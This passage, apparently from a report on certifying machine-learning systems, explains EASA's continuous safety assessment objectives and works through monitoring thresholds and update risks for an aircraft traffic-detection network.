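Recall figures are broader but less precise. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were associated with 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures don't measure drift, because a recalled device may have had its fault from the start.

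### EASA's continuous safety assessment

Aircraft makers already have to collect and investigate reports of problems. If EASA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive ordering owners to act by a deadline. EASA's guidance for machine learning adds two objectives.

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record. The records have to reveal problems and worsening trends in service and show whether the design assumptions still hold, particularly those about the operating domain. The applicant must also protect the records from corruption.

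Under Objective SA-03, measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods should be set in advance. The data should include accidents and near misses and let engineers find the cause of a problem. For aircraft, EASA suggests treating these checks like the maintenance tasks on which a safety assessment depends.

If 500 aeroplanes carry the traffic detector and have 10,000 encounters a year, the plan could be:

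| Measure | Target | Threshold for action | Evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with the sun behind the other aircraft | 4% | More than 4.5% | One year |
| Encounters outside the operating domain | At most 2% | More than 4% | Three months |
| Silent misses | At most 2 per 1,000 encounters | 11 or more | Three months |
| Near collisions after a missed or false warning | None | One | Immediate |

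The first threshold is 4.5% because at that share the network would miss about 10 in 10,000 encounters, which is its limit. If the true share stayed at 4%, three months' data would exceed the threshold by chance about 10% of the time. With a year's data, this would happen less than 1% of the time, but the team may learn of a real change months after it happens. The team could add a quarterly check with a higher threshold to catch large changes sooner.

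EASA also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service. Suppose 4% of encounters turn out to be outside the operating domain, twice the assumed share. The safety case's formula then gives 1.76 silent misses per 1,000 encounters for the network and monitor, up from 1.38. That leaves only 0.24 for all other causes, such as a dirty lens or a dead loudspeaker, so the developer should act before the total reaches 2.

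EASA expects better methods to emerge from experience. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the period after approval is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. It proposes extending assurance throughout the product's life, with monitoring for drift and oversight of retraining, but the framework is conceptual.

### Safety cases that update themselves

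A continuously updated safety case would link each claim to current test results and service records. If too many encounters fell outside the operating domain, the software would mark the affected claims as doubtful the same day. Zheng and colleagues similarly want the written contracts for learned components to be versioned along with the model, its data and the evidence from operation.

Some development systems already turn safety requirements into rules that a computer can check. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that automatically block an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origin. This is more reliable than relying on an engineer to notice an out-of-date test report.

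Letting the same software release updates is riskier. The developer wrote the rules, so an update can pass every check and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. An independent reviewer might have caught it. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it recognises that they add complexity and suggests clear boundaries on what the software may change.

Frequent updates also let more bad versions through. Suppose 10% of new versions exceed the limit and a test wrongly passes 5% of those. A bad version would reach pilots about once in 200 years with yearly updates, and about once every four years with weekly updates.

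Weekly testing would also need far more data than the fleet can supply. Testing each weekly version on 2,995 new encounters would take about 156,000 encounters a year, but the 500 aeroplanes have only 10,000, enough for three tests. A safety case could be updated every night, but most updates would add little evidence about the latest weights.

Slow review also keeps a faulty network in use for longer. If the approved network misses 7% of gliders and gliders make up 1% of encounters, the fleet will miss three or four gliders during a six-month review of the corrected version. The developer can reduce that risk by immediately warning pilots and telling them to avoid gliding areas. Software can safely trigger such restrictions without waiting for a reviewer, as long as an independent reviewer approves the new weights before they reach the aeroplanes.
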